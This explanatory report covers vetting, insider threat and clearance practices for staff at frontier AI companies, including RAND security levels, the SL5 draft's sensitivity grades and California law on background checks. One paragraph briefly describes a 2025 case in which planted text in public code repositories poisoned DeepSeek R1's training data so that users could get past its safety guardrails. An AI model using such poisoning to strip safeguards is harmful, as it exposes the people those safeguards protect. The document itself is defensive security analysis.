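# Vetting and Security Clearances for the Staff of Frontier AI Companies

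## Why AI companies vet their staff, and what a clearance is

Vetting means collecting information about a person to decide whether to trust them with particular access. Governments have long vetted the people who handle their secrets, but the problem is newer for frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI models. Their staff work every day with files and know-how that foreign states want, and an employee can hand these over without having to break in. An Anthropic job advertisement describes the company as "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for state and criminal attackers. The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a November 2026 news report, describes hiring for counter-intelligence posts as a new phenomenon at such firms.

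Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the risk that someone with authorised access harms the organisation, either deliberately or because someone else is using them. The National Insider Threat Task Force wrote the official US definition for government agencies in 2012. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that this definition covers insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

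### What an employee could take or damage

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model, adapt it by further training and profit from it without doing any research. The techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper are also a target, and are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, calls these "algorithmic insights". It cites an estimate that such techniques halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

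Stolen weights give the thief one working model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Using the method requires chips, data and engineers, so a criminal group would gain more from the weights, and a state with its own AI industry might prefer the method. A thief without those resources can still sell the method to someone better equipped.

Unreleased models belong on the list too. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary standard, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies on defences against the most capable states. They expect that, as AI systems take over more of AI research, more of a frontier model's value will come from work inside the company and less from sales to customers. If so, the model most worth stealing may be one that the public has never used.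 Their list of critical assets also includes research software, the data that goes into a model and the model's answers, which a rival can use to train a copy.

An insider can also do damage without taking anything. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft as the threats to American AI assets. One possible target is a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. IAPS's *AI Integrity* describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator in 2025 planted malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safety guardrails. He worked alone and from outside the company. An employee who prepares training data would have much easier access to it, and IAPS counts insiders among those who could do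 worse damage that is harder to detect.

### Where network defences stop

Firewalls, passwords and encryption keep out people who lack access, but an employee with a legitimate account can already get past them. In 2024, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with uploading more than 500 confidential files over roughly a year, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. They won a conviction in January 2026. RAND's scale of attackers puts an insider in the same class as a team of ten professional hackers with several months and up to $1 million to spend. The insider has far less money and skill, but defending against either takes a comparable investment.

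Technical controls can still narrow what an insider can do. In its *Issue Brief* on security practices, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends "least privilege", which gives each person only the access that the job needs, and "quorum-based" access, which requires two or more people to cooperate on any critical operation. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that even someone with full control of those machines could not quickly take a very large file.

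Such measures suit weights, which a company can keep in a few guarded places. They do much less to protect a training method that fits into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Conversations alone can be worth stealing. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 is accused of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room, and has pleaded not guilty. The company saw no sign that he had taken weights or source code.

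The specialists whom RAND consulted were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning the use of people to obtain secrets. There were only 20 of them, and their judgements about what is feasible are weaker evidence than a count of actual thefts. Their reasoning still holds up, because every access rule allows some people in, and the company has to decide who they are.

### Background checks, continuous vetting and clearances

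In a private background check, the employer or a firm it hires confirms a person's identity, past jobs and education and looks for a criminal record, as far as the law allows. This usually happens before the person starts work. The most thorough private check on offer, set out in the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, starts with a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's. For the most sensitive jobs, it adds interviews with the candidate and with references. It still uses only sources that a private firm may lawfully consult, whereas government agencies can also search federal financial and law enforcement databases.

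Continuous vetting consists of automated, repeated record checks on people who have already passed. US agencies used to repeat the whole investigation every five to ten years, which left long gaps in which a person's life could change unnoticed. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants, list seven kinds of information that the government's system now checks:

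- terrorism
- foreign travel
- suspicious financial activity
- criminal activity
- credit
- public records
- information specific to the agency

The system covers all federal employees, contractors and members of the armed services, with more checks for riskier positions. The people it covers must also report certain changes and worrying behaviour, both their own and other people's. A private company can copy the idea, but it cannot connect to the government's data.

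A security clearance is a government's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. In the background investigation, an investigator compares the applicant's questionnaire with records and, where the level of trust requires it, interviews the applicant and people who know them. In the adjudication, a trained government official reads the file and decides whether the applicant is eligible. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 per cent of federal background investigations. For clearances, adjudicators across the government apply one set of criteria, Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), but they can still reach different decisions because each agency judges risk against its own mission.

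A person needs more than a favourable decision to see a particular classified file. Walsh and colleagues give three conditions for access: an agency has found the person eligible, the sponsoring agency has granted the clearance, and the person has a validated need to know the specific information. Need-to-know means that the person's official duties require the information. An engineer who works on satellites has no right to read classified files about submarines, even with the highest clearance.

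Clearance levels are based on the harm that a leak could reasonably cause to national security. Leaking Confidential information could cause damage, leaking Secret information serious damage, and leaking Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is an addition to a Top Secret clearance, not a fourth level. It lets the holder see specific information inside a closed compartment.

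An AI company can borrow much of this structure even if none of its employees hold clearances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle for protecting training methods, so that fewer people know a complete secret and fewer devices store one. If vetting misses someone, that person can leak only what is in their own compartment.

### Valuable secrets that are not classified

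An AI company cannot rely on the government's clearance investigation to vet most of its staff. In the United States, a person needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor their clearance, and their duties must require access to classified information. Most employees of an AI company have no such duties. An engineer may work with a training recipe that was expensive to develop and that a foreign intelligence service may want, but the recipe is a trade secret that no official has classified, so working with it is not grounds for a clearance.

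The US government also vets people for "public trust" positions, which carry responsibility but involve no classified information. These positions are limited to people who work for the government or on its behalf, and most AI company staff do neither. A company with a classified contract can get some employees cleared for that work, but this doesn't cover the colleagues who build its commercial models.

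Thiergart and colleagues respond with a private imitation of the government's system. Their draft takes the government's rules for secure facilities and changes "Classified Information" to "SL5-protected information", meaning the most capable models and the secrets behind them. A company-run grade of trust replaces the clearance, and a company security officer approves the facility. They call this the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance programme, but leave open whether it is strong enough.

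Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company can probably protect its methods against criminal groups and disgruntled employees while keeping a recognisable corporate structure. Against the intelligence services of leading states, they expect it to need government-standard vetting, and they say it might be unable to take some measures at that level without government help. An ordinary company has no way to learn that a foreign service has met one of its employees unless the employee or the government tells it. Private vetting therefore looks adequate for part of the problem but weakest against the states that make the problem a matter of national security.

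### Malicious, coerced, recruited and careless insiders

Insiders do harm for different reasons, and the reason affects what a check could find. A malicious insider acts on their own behalf, out of resentment, greed or ambition. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, says there is compelling evidence that some types of insider crime are often preceded by workplace behaviour such as continuing disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues. Managers and personnel departments see this behaviour, but it doesn't appear in a criminal-records search. An insider motivated by greed may not show these signs at all. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, alleging that he had taken secrets to bring to OpenAI and had resigned three days after selling about $7 million of company stock. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade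 Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes him as one of the company's first engineers. If the allegations are true, the visible signs were a share sale and a sudden departure, and many honest employees also sell shares and leave suddenly.

A coerced insider acts under threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include extortion and seduction among the 44 methods of attack they list. The sign to look for is a pressure point, such as a debt or an affair, which may exist long before anyone exploits it. The approach can look like a chance meeting. A former CIA officer who now advises companies told The Straits Times that spies may try to befriend, blackmail or recruit executives through encounters at gyms and coffee shops. Coerced employees have a reason to ask for help that other insiders lack, provided they believe they can report the threat without losing their jobs. A vetting system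 that punishes every admission would discourage them from reporting it.

A recruited insider works for someone else by choice, usually for money or out of loyalty. The likely traces are payments, travel and undisclosed contacts. The government's continuous vetting covers seven kinds of information, two of which, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity, bear directly on these traces. Recruitment can happen years after hiring, when a clean background check is long out of date. It can also happen before hiring, when an intelligence service sends its own candidate through the company's interviews. A pre-hire check is most likely to catch this second kind of insider, whose weak points are their identity, work history and references.

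Background checks do little to reduce the risk from careless insiders, who have no motive to leak and so may have nothing in their past to find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts saw a major risk in employees who let sensitive information slip in casual conversation, at conferences or on social occasions. A skilled questioner can draw out a training method from someone who thinks they are discussing research with a peer. Staff training, clear labels on sensitive material and rules that limit what each person knows all help.

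A company starting from nothing first grades its jobs by the access they give, because that access determines how deeply to check each person. It then checks the people in those jobs, within the limits of employment and privacy law. It keeps checking after they are hired, because employees may later fall into debt, become resentful or be targeted for recruitment. It seeks government help with the jobs a hostile state would target, through classified contracts, shared information or new legislation. All of this takes time, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need the highest levels of protection to plan their personnel security programmes now, even if full implementation is years away.

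## Grading jobs by access and checking the people in them

A company that checks everyone alike puts too much effort into checking people who could do little harm and too little into checking the few who could do a lot. The US government avoids this by rating each job before investigating the person. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), require agencies to use a common tool, the Position Designation System. Agencies assess a job's duties and the damage that misconduct in it could cause, and the result determines how deep the investigation goes.

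Other organisations also consider risks or roles before they screen people. In Britain, the Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) puts an insider threat risk assessment before pre-vetting screening. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025), which applies to the people who look after the master signing key of the internet's address system, defines trusted roles before covering background checks.

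For an AI company, the rating depends on what someone in the job could copy, change or overhear, and on whether they would need a second person's approval first. Job titles are a poor guide to this. A systems administrator may never read a research paper yet be able to open every folder that holds one. An assistant who keeps an executive's diary knows whom the executive is meeting. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to review the ratings every year, and whenever a job's duties or access change significantly.

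### RAND's security levels for weights and know-how

The company also has to decide which attackers it wants to keep out. The usual scale comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time and money and defines a security level against each. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, so a company can now aim for different levels for its weights and its training methods. If it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights, it might choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the training methods.

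The table shows the attacker at each level and the main measures affecting staff that apply to know-how. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures for staff who handle know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Non-disclosure agreements |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers, sharing research only with teams that need it |
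| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour, a list of authorised people for each compartment |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state behind them | Reporting of relationships, strict travel rules, compulsory holidays and job rotation, remote work only from approved places |
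| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state behind them | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent check, no remote work, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one top compartment |

The definitions are more tentative at higher levels. A level 4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority operations. The measures are benchmarks based on expert judgement, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they are not a complete standard that a company could certify itself against.

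Level 3 covers ordinary insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect employees planted by a foreign intelligence service to remain difficult to detect even at level 4, where the main defence is to confine each person to a single area of knowledge. They describe level 5's use of cleared staff as a more direct but still imperfect defence.

Their experts overwhelmingly agreed that personnel security deserves investment. Some wanted the strictest measures and others worried about productivity, but neither group generally denied the threat or the damage such measures would do to productivity. They disagreed about whether protecting a given company's secrets justified that damage.

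### Why know-how draws in more staff

RAND's security benchmark calls for keeping model weights on servers and off laptops from level 2 upwards, so the people who need close checks are mostly those who run the servers or need the weights for their work.

A training recipe spreads much further. It can exist at once as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories. Engineers need the code to use the method, infrastructure and IT staff may need access to keep systems running, and executives may see the method in a slideshow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that determine how hard an insight is to secure: how many people need it, its size and complexity, where it is stored, and how much an outsider can infer from the finished product.

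Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models but compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Internal AI tools enlarge the group again, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show employees restricted material they have no authority to open. In November 2026, Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, cited a court filing which said that the OpenAI engineer the FBI arrested in October had used an internal AI tool to find company documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. A company that rates a job only by the folders its holder can open will rate it too low if the holder's AI assistant can open more.

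The company can respond by checking more people or by giving fewer people access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit access through formal compartments, which they introduce at level 3. Each compartment has a documented purpose, a codeword and a list of named people, and the company also keeps the key to the codewords secret. Compartments make research harder, because a scientist often needs to combine ideas from several areas, and at level 5 nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments.

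### The five Sensitivity Levels

In version 0.1 of their draft standard, dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues propose that a company assign every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The level depends on the position's access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", the ones the company has decided need the highest protection. The draft describes which positions belong at the lowest and highest levels, and leaves the exact boundaries to a companion document of November 2025, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*.

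| Level | Who falls in it | Checks before access | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Staff with baseline corporate access | "Private SF-86" disclosure form | Standard non-disclosure agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Staff with more access than SenL-1; boundary set in the companion framework | Same form | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Intermediate access; boundary set in the companion framework | Same form | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
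| SenL-4 | High access, short of custody of the weights; boundary set in the companion framework | Same form, plus verified interviews with the candidate and references | Also gives notice of travel and accepts that critical operations need two people |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights, each within a compartment | Same form and interviews as SenL-4 | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

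People who need a US government clearance fill out a questionnaire called the SF-86. They report where they have lived, worked and travelled, who their relatives are, which foreigners they know, what they owe and whether they have been in trouble with the police. The private version follows this model.

Staff at every access level fill in the form, so even those with baseline access disclose a lot about themselves. This helps when someone moves to a more sensitive job, because their history is already on file. But the company also ends up holding a record of its employees' debts, relatives and past mistakes, which a foreign recruiter would want. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management reported that hackers had taken its background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A company that adopts the form should guard the answers as closely as it guards its research.

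The draft leaves some doubt about how many people need SenL-5, whose label suggests a handful of custodians. Thiergart and colleagues also reserve unescorted entry to "Red Zones", the hardened areas that house the protected network, for SenL-5 holders. Every place from which someone can reach that network, including any remote office, is in a Red Zone. Read literally, this means that a researcher who uses the network every day needs either SenL-5 or a SenL-5 escort all day. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a working text of the same control, refers more narrowly to people with unescorted access to the "Weight Enclaves", the inner areas that hold the models. Depending on the wording used, a company could have to put dozens of people or most of its research staff through its deepest check.

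That working text also offers two routes to the highest grades. In a formal partnership, the government would use its own investigators and adjudicators, which gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. Otherwise, the company would run the SenL scheme itself, preferably with information from the government. Companies may get some official help. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of support for companies that agree to work with the government to secure their models.

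New employees usually want to start before their checks are complete. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting if the company adds compensating controls, but they again leave the details to the companion framework. The company could use controls described elsewhere in the draft, such as having a SenL-5 colleague escort the newcomer, logging everything the newcomer does, and requiring a second person's approval for critical commands. The simplest option is to start the newcomer on work that involves no protected model.

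### The checks in order

The government's procedure has up to six main steps, according to RAND's *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*. It starts with a conditional job offer, followed by a questionnaire and an initial screening. A private company can sensibly follow the same order, subject to the laws on what it may ask and when. The company then checks the applicant's answers to the questionnaire, starting with the cheap searches and leaving the long interviews until last.

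The company checks identity first because every later search depends on the right name and date of birth. It compares original documents with the candidate in person and traces earlier names and addresses. These checks catch a borrowed passport or a candidate who sends someone else to the interview. An ordinary private employer generally cannot run the candidate's fingerprints through the FBI's files, so a well-made false identity with a plausible history may get through.

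Searching the sanctions lists takes minutes. The US Treasury and Commerce departments publish the names of people, companies and universities that Americans are restricted from dealing with, and the employer looks up both the candidate and the candidate's past employers. A match may be a coincidence, especially when a name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Finding no match proves little, because an intelligence service has no reason to send someone whose name is already on a public list. Companies can't search the government's classified records, which might include less obvious names.

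The company asks universities and former employers to confirm a candidate's degrees, job titles and dates. It should find the contact details itself, since a dishonest candidate can put a friend's number on a CV. It can also read a researcher's papers and talk to their co-authors. These checks tend to reveal invented jobs and unexplained gaps, but they often miss misconduct, because many employers confirm titles and dates but won't add anything that might get them sued. The company also has to rely on the candidate to say whether an agency ever refused them a clearance, which a government investigator could look up.

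Court records show convictions, lawsuits and bankruptcies. In the United States they are spread across federal, state and county courts, so the searcher uses the addresses the candidate listed to decide where to look. For an AI company, a civil case can matter as much as a conviction, for instance when a former employer has accused the candidate of taking files. Sealed cases and ongoing investigations won't appear, and records from courts abroad may be unavailable.

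With a candidate's permission, an American employer can obtain a credit report, which shows loans, missed payments and debts in collection. These reports are good at revealing money trouble but much worse at revealing unexplained wealth, because they don't list bank balances, gifts or accounts abroad. Someone already paid by a foreign intelligence service might have an excellent credit report. Banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and government investigators can use that information in ways that a private firm cannot.

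To learn about a candidate's foreign ties, the company depends heavily on what the candidate discloses. It can look for undeclared university posts in published papers and for directorships in company registers, but it can't see border records or visa files, or know whether an intelligence service has taken an interest in a relative. An honest candidate with a large family abroad will therefore look riskier on paper than a dishonest one who leaves that section of the form blank. This is one reason to follow the form with a conversation and to ask everyone in the same grade the same questions.

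In the interviews for SenL-4 and SenL-5, the interviewer goes through the form with the candidate and asks about anything that conflicts with the records, then talks to references about the candidate's character and reliability. The candidate's chosen references will mostly be friendly, so a careful interviewer asks each of them who else knows the candidate well. Interviews can reveal things that may not appear in any record, such as resentment, heavy drinking or a secret that someone else could exploit. Private interviewers have less leverage than official ones because a candidate who lies to a prospective employer usually risks only losing the job, whereas lying to a federal investigator is a crime.

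### From findings to a decision

For clearances, adjudicators then judge the findings against the thirteen guidelines in SEAD 4, in force since June 2017. Four concern loyalties and outside ties: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. Six cover behaviour and health: sexual behaviour, personal conduct, alcohol consumption, drug involvement, psychological conditions and criminal conduct. The remaining three cover financial considerations, the handling of protected information and the use of information technology.

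The heading "foreign influence" covers cases where someone could put pressure on the candidate through people or property abroad, even if the candidate has done nothing wrong. "Foreign preference" covers the candidate's own actions in favour of another country. "Personal conduct" includes dishonesty, above all deliberate lies during the vetting.

Each guideline states a concern, then lists facts that may raise it and facts that may mitigate it. Under financial considerations, for example, unpaid debts raise the concern. They count less against a candidate if they came from something largely outside the candidate's control, such as illness or divorce, and the candidate acted responsibly afterwards. Keeping to a repayment plan also helps.

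SEAD 4 requires the adjudicator to judge the "whole person" by weighing everything known about the candidate, good and bad, rather than adding up points. The directive lists nine factors to consider, including how serious the conduct was, how recent and frequent it was, how old the person was at the time, whether they acted voluntarily and why, whether they have changed, how open they are to pressure, and how likely they are to do it again. A pattern of poor judgement can lead to refusal even when no single incident would. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favour of national security, which in practice means against the candidate.

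A company can borrow the method more easily than the list, because employment law restricts how a private employer may use several of the guidelines, notably those on psychological conditions and foreign preference. The rule about doubt may also be harder for a company to apply. An agency that turns down an applicant can often find another, but there may be very few people who can do a particular piece of AI research. If a company has doubts about giving someone the most sensitive access, it can still hire them at a lower access grade.

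### An invented case

Suppose a company wants to hire an engineer for its training systems. She is 34, moved to the United States as a student and is now an American citizen. The job is SenL-4 because she would handle covered models with a colleague's approval. Her parents and brother live in a country whose intelligence service is known to collect foreign technology, and her brother works for a state-owned telephone company. She owes $85,000, of which about $60,000 paid for her father's heart surgery. The rest is on credit cards, and two accounts are overdue.

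She has declared all this on the form. Checks of her identity, degrees, previous jobs, sanctions lists and court records find no problems, but her credit report shows another $4,000 of card debt that she left out.

In the interview she says that the lender sold this debt to a collection agency and that she thought it was part of another account. She brings the letters, and the dates match her explanation. The adjudicator accepts that she left the debt out by mistake. If she had hidden it on purpose, that would have mattered far more than the amount she owed, because the company would have had to doubt the rest of the form, including the parts about her family that it cannot verify.

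The debt falls under the financial guideline. Most of it comes from a medical emergency, which counts in her favour, but she has neglected two accounts and has no repayment plan, which counts against her. Her new salary would let her pay off the cards within a year.

The guideline on foreign influence applies because of her family. She speaks to her parents every week and sends them money, so the tie is close. In her favor, she has lived in America for 16 years, her husband and children are there, and she answered every question about her brother without hesitation. The company can't find out whether her brother's employer works with the intelligence service.

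Considered separately, both problems look manageable. Together they are worse, because someone who wanted her help could offer money and threaten her family at the same time. The adjudicator hires her at SenL-3 for six months and sets four conditions:

- She agrees a repayment plan with a credit counsellor and shows that she is keeping to it.
- She reports any approach from an official of her family's country, and any change in her brother's job.
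- She tells the company before she travels there, and she leaves her work devices at home.
- She works on one project, without access to the weights.

The company names a security officer she can call if anyone pressures her relatives, and promises that asking for help won't count against her. After six months the adjudicator reviews her case again and can move her to SenL-4. A missed payment with a good explanation would delay the move, while an undisclosed meeting with a foreign official would probably rule it out.

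A government adjudicator has a comparable option under SEAD 4, which allows eligibility with conditions such as extra monitoring, limits on access or regular financial statements. The adjudicator would also know more about the brother.

### What the companies are known to do

AI companies publish little about how they screen their staff. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other American technology companies had tightened vetting of employees and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage. The companies' safety policies concentrate on protecting assets. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the security of model weights among the elements they share.

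OpenAI used what it called "information tenting" to limit how many employees could see sensitive work, such as new algorithms and products, and where they could discuss it, according to a July 2025 Financial Times report summarized by Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. The company also installed fingerprint scanners in its offices and blocked outside connections from its computers unless someone had approved them.

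The November 2026 Reuters account describes a less orderly system. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation had been on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Slack, a chat service. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

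OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. The company and one of the five sources also said it has since restricted access to sensitive work. Another person said a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI's spokesperson said recent actions show the security programme "doing its job". These replies concern systems and access, and don't cover which employees the company screens or how deeply.

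Both versions could be largely true. The weights may have been well protected while much of the technical staff had access to training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this difficulty, and it is not unique to OpenAI. In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contact details and basic user account records.

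Lisa Thiergart, who directs the SL5 Task Force, thought most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3 on RAND's scale for the security of model weights, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. The companies don't publish their levels, so she presented this as her own rough estimate in *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI hosts online.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Shared code makes research faster, but it also raises the grade of everyone who can read it. If a repository holds a secret that warrants SenL-4 protection, every engineer with access needs a SenL-4 check, whatever they work on. A company that splits the repository has far fewer people to interview.

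## What employment and privacy law lets a company ask

Even after a company has graded its jobs, the law limits what it can ask the people in them. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, as Just Security notes, and California restricts background checks more tightly than federal law does. The rules are spread across several laws. Some apply when an outside firm does the checking, and others protect particular facts, such as arrests or debts. California's constitution also gives people a right to privacy that binds private employers. In *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), the state's supreme court weighed how serious an intrusion was against the reasons for it. A company can therefore defend a deep check more easily if it ties the check to a job's access than if it runs the same check on everyone.

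Employment and privacy law affects the "Private SF-86", the disclosure form that Thiergart and colleagues want staff at every grade to fill in. The government's version includes questions about mental health, past drug use and sealed court cases. An employer in California that used that version unchanged would break several laws.

### Reports from outside investigators

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), passed in 1970, covers more than credit. It applies whenever an employer gets a report about someone from a consumer reporting agency, a firm that gathers and sells information about people. The employer must first tell the candidate that it may get a report, in a document that contains nothing else, and get the candidate's written consent. If the employer then wants to reject the candidate because of the report, it must first give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The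 candidate can dispute errors with the agency, which usually has 30 days to investigate.

Extra rules apply to reports based on interviews. The candidate can ask what the inquiry covers. If an acquaintance says something damaging, the agency must try to confirm it with someone with independent knowledge, unless the acquaintance was the best possible source.

California passed its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) in 1975. The act gives people additional rights over reports on their character, reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (California)*. Section 1786.16 of the Civil Code contains employers' main duties. The legislature last amended that section in 2010, according to Counsel Stack's 2026 copy, *California § 1786.16*.

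According to the text on FindLaw, the employer's notice must name the agency, state the purpose of the report and describe the nature and scope of the investigation. The candidate must consent in writing. The employer must also provide a box that the candidate can tick to request a copy of the report. If the candidate ticks it, the employer must send the copy within three business days of receiving the report.

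Federal law requires an employer to give someone a copy of their background report when it is about to reject them. Under ICRAA, anyone who ticks the box to request a copy gets one, including people the company hires. An employer that violates ICRAA can owe an individual their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal costs.

These duties continue after hiring, because ICRAA's definition of employment purposes, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.2*, includes promotion, reassignment and retention. A company that wants an outside report before moving an engineer to a more sensitive grade must therefore give notice and get consent. It is less clear whether one signature can cover years of repeated reports, so a careful employer gets a new one each time. A 2019 California bill, reproduced by LegiPlex, described state law on disclosure and consent as operating "somewhat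 differently" from federal law.

California also bars a background-check agency from reporting a conviction more than seven years after the disposition, release or parole, although federal law allows it to report a conviction of any age. The law firm Proskauer's *Kemp v. Superior Court, 86 Cal. App. 5th 981 (2022)* (2023) summarises a 2022 appeal case in which an agency had told an employer in 2020 about an applicant's 2011 conviction. The employer withdrew its job offer, and the applicant sued the agency.

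Federal law sets a seven-year limit for most other negative information, but lifts it for jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which would include most technical jobs at an AI company. California has no such exception for well-paid staff. The copy of section 1786.18 at Counsel Stack has only two exceptions, for large life insurance policies and for employers that a government regulator explicitly requires to look for older records.

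The same section bars agencies from reporting medical debt. If the engineer in the invented case owed a hospital directly for her father's surgery, the company would probably learn about the largest part of her debt only from her.

### What an employer can find out for itself

ICRAA has much less effect when a company uses its own staff to vet candidates. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.55* does not change other law on reference checks, background investigations and credential checks that an employer carries out without an agency. A company's own investigators can call universities, read a candidate's papers, interview references and write an assessment, and ICRAA gives the candidate no right to a copy.

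There is an exception for public records, which here means records of arrests, indictments, convictions, civil cases, tax liens and unpaid judgments. An employer that looks these up itself must send the person a copy within seven days, according to FindLaw's text of section 1786.53. A candidate can waive this right by ticking a box, but the waiver doesn't count if the employer then rejects or penalises the person because of the record.

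An employer that suspects someone of misconduct can order an outside report on them without the notice and consent that California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) normally requires. It can also wait until its inquiry ends to show that person any public records it has gathered. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide, adds that some duties still apply if the employer acts against the person. The exemption depends on suspicion of a particular individual, so a company can't use it to screen every new hire in secret.

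A candidate may still be able to see an in-house assessment under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which since January 2023 has fully covered the data that larger businesses hold on applicants and employees. The company has to tell people what data it collects and why, and they can ask to see or correct that data. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that inferences a business draws about a person also count as personal information. The company can withhold some material, including privileged communications, but sending a routine vetting file to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged.

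### Convictions, debts and private life

California's Fair Chance Act forbids most employers from asking about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. The employer must then consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. If it still wants to withdraw the offer, it must name the conviction, provide any report it used and wait at least five business days for a reply. It may not consider expunged convictions or arrests that led to no conviction, although it can ask about charges still awaiting trial. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally bars employers from considering convictions more than seven years old.

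The Fair Chance Act makes an exception where another law requires the employer to check criminal records. Recording Law's *California Background Check Laws (2026 Guide)* (2026) lists jobs that need a federal clearance as exempt. For most jobs at AI companies, no law requires a criminal record check, even when the work is sensitive.

The rules on credit reports suit AI companies better. Section 1024.5 of the Labor Code bans employers from using them except on eight grounds. One covers people with access to trade secrets, defined as information whose economic value depends on secrecy and which the company makes reasonable efforts to protect. This ground fits engineers who work on the model weights or unpublished training methods, but not a receptionist with baseline access. The employer must tell the candidate in advance which ground it relies on, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1785.20.5*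 sets out.

Section 1024.5 restricts credit reports but doesn't mention questions. A company could therefore ask all its staff about their debts, though it could check only some employees' answers with a credit bureau. It would still need a reason for asking that could withstand a privacy claim. It also can't ask applicants what they earned in earlier jobs, which makes it harder to tell whether someone is living beyond their means.

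Section 980 of the Labor Code bars employers from asking for passwords to personal social media accounts or asking someone to open an account in front of them. It also bars asking people to "divulge any personal social media", and it defines social media broadly enough to include text messages and email. A question about private accounts on the vetting form would therefore be risky. Investigators can still read public posts, and if the company suspects an employee of misconduct, it can ask for material it reasonably believes is relevant to the inquiry.

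The Labor Code also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and protects both applicants and staff from retaliation. A company therefore cannot refuse an engineer access because they campaign for a pause in AI development. It can still consider undisclosed payments from a foreign government, whatever cause they support.

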